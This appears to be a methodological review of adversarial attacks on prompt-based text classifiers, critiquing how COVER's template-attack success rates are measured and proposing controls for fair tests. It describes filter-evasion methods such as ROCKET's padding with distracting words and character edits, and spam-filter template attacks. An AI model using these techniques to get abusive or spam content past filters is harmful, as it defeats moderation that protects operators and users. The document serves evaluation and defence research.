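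An attack that makes the classifier give the same answer for every input scores higher when there are more classes. If the data is balanced across C classes and the classifier was equally accurate on each, the attack changes (C − 1)/C of the correct predictions. That is 75% for four news topics and 93% for DBPedia's fourteen classes.

An attacker with a specific goal may need only one of the two templates. A spammer wants the filter to pass spam and gains nothing when the filter blocks ordinary mail. A template that makes the filter label every message "legitimate" lets all the spam through, yet its success rate is only 50%. COVER's rate counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't show how useful the attack would be to a spammer.

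### Telling a constant answer from a confused one

Accuracy alone can't show how an altered template has affected a classifier. The next table gives three possible outcomes for equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The last column is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher positive score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 50% means the scores rank reviews no better than chance.

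| Effect of the template | Positive reviews right (%) | Negative reviews right (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every positive score but keeps the order | 0 | 100 | 50 | As high as before |
| Makes the scores random | 50 | 50 | 50 | About 50% |
| Reverses most answers | 10 | 10 | 10 | Far below 50% |

The operator could repair the classifier by moving the threshold in the first case, but not in the second. If favorable reviews in the first case now score around 0.25 and unfavorable ones around 0.05, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 restores the right labels without changing the template.

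To find out which case applies to COVER, someone would have to run each stored template on the whole test set and report the predictions separately for positive and negative texts. Tan and colleagues don't report results by class or how many successes came from the stored templates.

Models do sometimes give the same answer regardless of the input. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, asked models whether to escalate or hold invented support tickets, half of which should have been escalated. Llama-3.1-8B was right 63.8% of the time. When they renamed the two options A and B but kept the definitions, it chose the same class for 98.6% of the tickets and its accuracy fell to 51.4%. When they swapped the two options' names, it gave the same answer for every ticket.

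Azizi and colleagues detect this by measuring what they call state-blindness, the share of texts for which the model gives the same answer as for an empty text. In the last case it was 100%. The same check would work on COVER's stored templates with only one extra query per template.

### Has the attacker changed the question?

An attack shows that a classifier is wrong only if the right answer is the same before and after the attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) calls the right answer the "should-be" output and says that changing it defeats the purpose of an adversarial example. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" in a review and the classifier then labels the review negative, this doesn't show an error, because the right answer has changed too.

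COVER changes the template but not the review, so the reviewer's opinion stays the same. However, several of the ten rules can change which word correctly describes that opinion. For example, a favorable review might be followed by "The sentiment is little [MASK]". If "little" means "not very", then "terrible" is the sensible completion, because the sentiment is not very terrible. The verbalizer maps "terrible" to "negative", so COVER records a success even though the model has completed the sentence correctly. An unfavorable review would likewise be classified as "positive", so one such template could reverse almost every prediction.

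Adding "sad" before and after the template raises a different problem, because the model receives a single string in which nothing marks "sad" as part of the template rather than the review. A person who read "I left the cinema smiling. sad The sentiment is great sad" might reasonably wonder what the writer felt. Moving the gap, as in "The [MASK] sentiment is", is easier to defend as a test because "great" is still the natural word for a favorable review, even though the sentence is ungrammatical.

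When an altered template changes the instruction itself, whether the resulting wrong label counts as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. Wrong labels harm the operator of a filter even if they are reasonable under the altered template. A robustness measurement should not count these cases as failures, because the model followed the instruction it was given.

Liu and colleagues apply the stricter standard to FlipJev. Their suffix may not contain words that name the question's subject, and they place attacks that change the content's meaning in a separate threat model. A comparable rule for COVER would ban "sad" and "little" from sentiment templates. The six character rules, the moved gap and the swapped words would remain, but Tan and colleagues don't report how well these work without the added words.

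People could also judge the altered templates directly. Webson, Loo and colleagues did this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) for another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They collected 597 responses from online workers and discarded 93 that were implausibly fast. Some workers saw an instruction for a different task, such as deciding whether the two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the two tasks have opposite answers, so each reply showed which task the worker had done.

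The human workers followed the misleading instructions. When given the question about sameness of meaning, they scored zero on the original task, while GPT-4 and an older model, T0++, answered as if the instruction hadn't changed. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like the workers than the other models did, though its results varied a lot. When the instruction was an irrelevant remark about Middle English, the workers ignored it and were right 79% of the time.

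Changing an instruction can change the answer a sensible reader gives, while adding irrelevant words usually doesn't. COVER's successes with the rule that produces "The sentiment is little" would be weak evidence of flaws in the model if people filled the gap after those words with "terrible" for a favorable review. This objection wouldn't apply if people still wrote "great".

### Do attackers need to be subtle?

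Most attacks on input texts try to make changes that people won't notice. In the paper that introduced ROCKET, Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers have no reason to hide their changes. Someone who wants to post an abusive message needs it to pass the filter and still read as abuse, and odd spacing prevents neither. They also see only whether the message was accepted, can't send hundreds of trial versions, and probably know nothing about language models. Chen and colleagues collected such posts in Chinese from social media, with characters substituted or missing and irrelevant words added to get past filters.

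ROCKET imitates these habits. It first adds distracting words typical of the class the attacker wants. For abusive tweets, which average 14 words, it appended 180 copies of "peace". It then picks a few words of the original text at a time, alters their characters using five rules, and queries the classifier after each change until the label flips or it reaches its limit.

Chen and colleagues did not require the changes to be subtle, but they still checked whether the meaning survived. For each attack, three people compared 100 altered texts per task with the originals and scored how much of the harmful meaning remained, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). The table gives these scores for abusive texts, along with success rates and query counts for the tweets in HSOL.

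| Attack | Success rate (%) | Queries per text | Surviving meaning (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms | 10.4 | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack, replaces words with BERT's suggestions | 56.8 | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, edits characters heavily | 85.4 | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4 | 19 | 1.98 |

DeepWordBug has the highest success rate, but its altered texts scored about 1 on average, which the scale defines as ambiguous, while almost all of ROCKET's remained abusive. If a tweet is no longer abusive after it is altered, the filter is right to let it through.

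In reply, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) accept in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that the meaning must survive, but argue that most harmful text must also convince a human reader. A phishing email in strange English that gets past the filter still fails to fool its recipient. They showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original's, but they also mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals.

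The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the right criteria depend on the threat model. Chen and colleagues are right about abuse, because an insult is still offensive with a space inserted in the middle, but Dyrmishi and colleagues have the better case for fraud.

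Neither argument fully applies to templates. The template attacker doesn't change the message, so its meaning is preserved and its recipient never sees the damaged wording. The operator might notice it, however, so bluntness is safe for the attacker only if nobody reads the template. Chen and colleagues also base their case for bluntness on people trying to get their own messages past a filter. Tan and colleagues apply those people's habits to template attacks, which require access to the template that those people don't have.

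COVER also changed the nature of a rule it borrowed from Chen and colleagues. They chose distracting words that would not interfere with the task, such as "peace", which doesn't make an insult any less insulting. COVER's version uses "sad", which bears directly on a question about sentiment.

### How much does wording matter without an attacker?

An attack result needs a baseline because accuracy also varies without an attack. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates and combined them with 13 sets of answer words. They tuned models of several sizes on up to 256 examples, using the same four random samples throughout.

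The task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With 32 examples, their main model averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across templates and samples. A result one standard deviation below the average would look like the effect of a modest attack.

They also tested T0++ without tuning, which is closer to an attacker's situation. It scored 78% both with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying" and with an instruction to judge whether the text was grammatical. If it had followed the second instruction, it would have scored 52.7%. So even when the weights stay fixed, a drastic change in a template's meaning can leave the score unchanged.

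The answer words mattered much more than the template. When Webson and Pavlick swapped "yes" and "no" and tuned the model on 32 examples with the swapped words, its median accuracy was 22.2 points lower, even though it could have learned the new meanings from those examples.

In a later study of prompt sensitivity, Pecher and colleagues tried ten bare prompts on each multiple-choice task. Someone who kept only the worst prompt for each task could also report a large drop in performance without having designed an attack.

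### When a model follows an option's name

Typed decision models let a developer give each permitted answer a short name and a definition. The name works roughly like the verbalizer's word, and the definition states the rule. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested what happens when the two conflict. For example, "yes" might normally be paired with "A human should inspect this run" and "no" with "No human attention is warranted". They swapped the names and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should still choose the same definition and therefore return the other name.

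They asked 1,200 such questions about invoices, software agents, security alerts and customer service. The table shows how often the chosen definition changed for Laya, a small open model, and Jev, a commercial one.

| Names exchanged | Laya (%) | Jev (%) |
|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9 | 32.5 |
| true / false | 49.7 | 31.9 |
| positive / negative | 48.3 | 4.2 |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| A / B | 6.0 | 1.7 |

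The last two rows are a control. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the request in the same way, but neither name suggests an answer, so the extra 70 points for swapping "yes" and "no" on Laya come from what the words mean. Random strings such as "xg6a6" behaved much like the numbers. Because Jev's answers vary between identical requests, Sun and colleagues also repeated 300 questions unchanged, and at most 1.3% of the answers differed.

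Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered Laya's AUC from 93.8% to 23.2%, which means the swap reversed most of its ranking. Swapping "positive" and "negative" changed nearly half of its decisions but lowered its AUC only from 82.6% to 75.8%. Two edits can therefore both flip many labels but differ greatly in how much they change the model's ranking.

This evidence is cleaner than COVER's in one respect, because the request includes the definitions. The right answer is therefore clear, and nobody can defend the flipped decision as a fair reading of an ambiguous sentence.

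Azizi and colleagues traced the cause to how the software assembles the request. Laya's code puts each name in front of its definition, while VON, another open model, receives only the definitions. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input without changing its weights, its answers no longer depended on the names. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to VON's input, its accuracy on three public tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

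They also measured how much the definitions contribute. On those public tasks, Laya scored 84.9% with names and definitions and 85.6% with names alone. In the invented support tickets, where only the definitions stated the rule, its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 89.3% when the options were called A and B instead of "escalate" and "hold". A developer can check a hosted model by sending the same question twice with different option names. If the probabilities change more than they do between identical requests, the names are affecting the decision.

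None of these experiments involved an attacker, but they show that editing a few short words in the developer's part of the request can do as much damage as many of the searched templates.

### Weak classifiers and lucky guesses

COVER's results on the fake reviews in CGFake are weak evidence because the classifiers averaged only 62.5% accuracy. As a rough estimate, suppose a classifier with that accuracy reliably labels a share k of the reviews correctly and picks labels at random for the rest, getting half of those right. Then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.625, so k is 25%. Random picks account for the other 37.5 percentage points of accuracy, or 60% of the correct answers.

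The same calculation gives 42% for the hateful tweets in HSOL, where accuracy was 70.5%, and about 20% for SST-2. Real classifiers' outputs don't divide neatly into informed predictions and guesses, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how many "successes" may be overturned guesses.

Some of the classifiers behind the 62.5% average may also have learned nothing. Suppose one answers "genuine" to every review with the clean template. On balanced data it is right half the time, always on genuine reviews. A template that makes it answer "fake" every time then has a success rate of 100%, though accuracy stays at 50%.

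Weakness may not be the whole explanation on CGFake, because detectors of machine-written reviews may be fragile even when they are accurate. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on the full data set and reached 99.1%, so the task isn't hard with enough examples. ROCKET still changed 97.2% of that classifier's correct predictions by editing the reviews.

Few-shot tuning adds another source of random variation. COVER's victim models were tuned on eight examples per class, and a different eight could have produced a noticeably better or worse classifier. Tan and colleagues report averages without any spread. Xu and colleagues report a spread, and it is very wide. On fake reviews, one set of AToP triggers succeeded 49.4% of the time, plus or minus 39.6 points across four templates. If 39.6 is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average is about 20 points.

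### What a fair test needs

Each control in the table rules out a way of getting a high success rate that has little to do with the attack itself.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random edits of the same size | Any change to the template would have done the damage |
| Several tuning runs with different examples | The victim was an unusually weak classifier |
| Results for each true class, with the AUC | The altered template produces a constant answer |
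| Equal query budgets | One method simply had more tries |
| A frozen template tested on new texts | The result depends on choosing a template for each text |
| Human answers to the altered template | The right answer changed |

The random edits should use neutral words in the same positions as "sad" and "little", much as Sun and colleagues used 0 and 1. The random search should also record and reuse its past successes, as COVER does. It might then also find two constant templates and score close to 100%. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much COVER's choice of rules contributes to its score.

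A limit on iterations per text can favor an attack that learns from one text to the next. COVER and its baselines were all limited to 30 iterations per text, but COVER's first attempt on the hundredth text uses what it learned from the previous 99. A limit on total iterations across the whole test would make the comparison fairer.

*JevOut* (2026), which studies natural-sounding context that changes decisions, is a good model for counting attempts and successes. It allows up to 64 scored attempts per decision, gives the same limit to a simpler method that generates each new context independently, and includes failed searches in the denominator. On Jev, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 312 of 508 initially correct decisions, or 61.4%. The 95% interval is about 57% to 66%, using the study's Wilson method.

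Given the 6.3-point spread that Webson and Pavlick measured, averaging accuracy over ten tuning runs should bring its standard error down to about two points. Ten runs take very little compute when the victim models are as small as BERT and each is tuned on sixteen examples.
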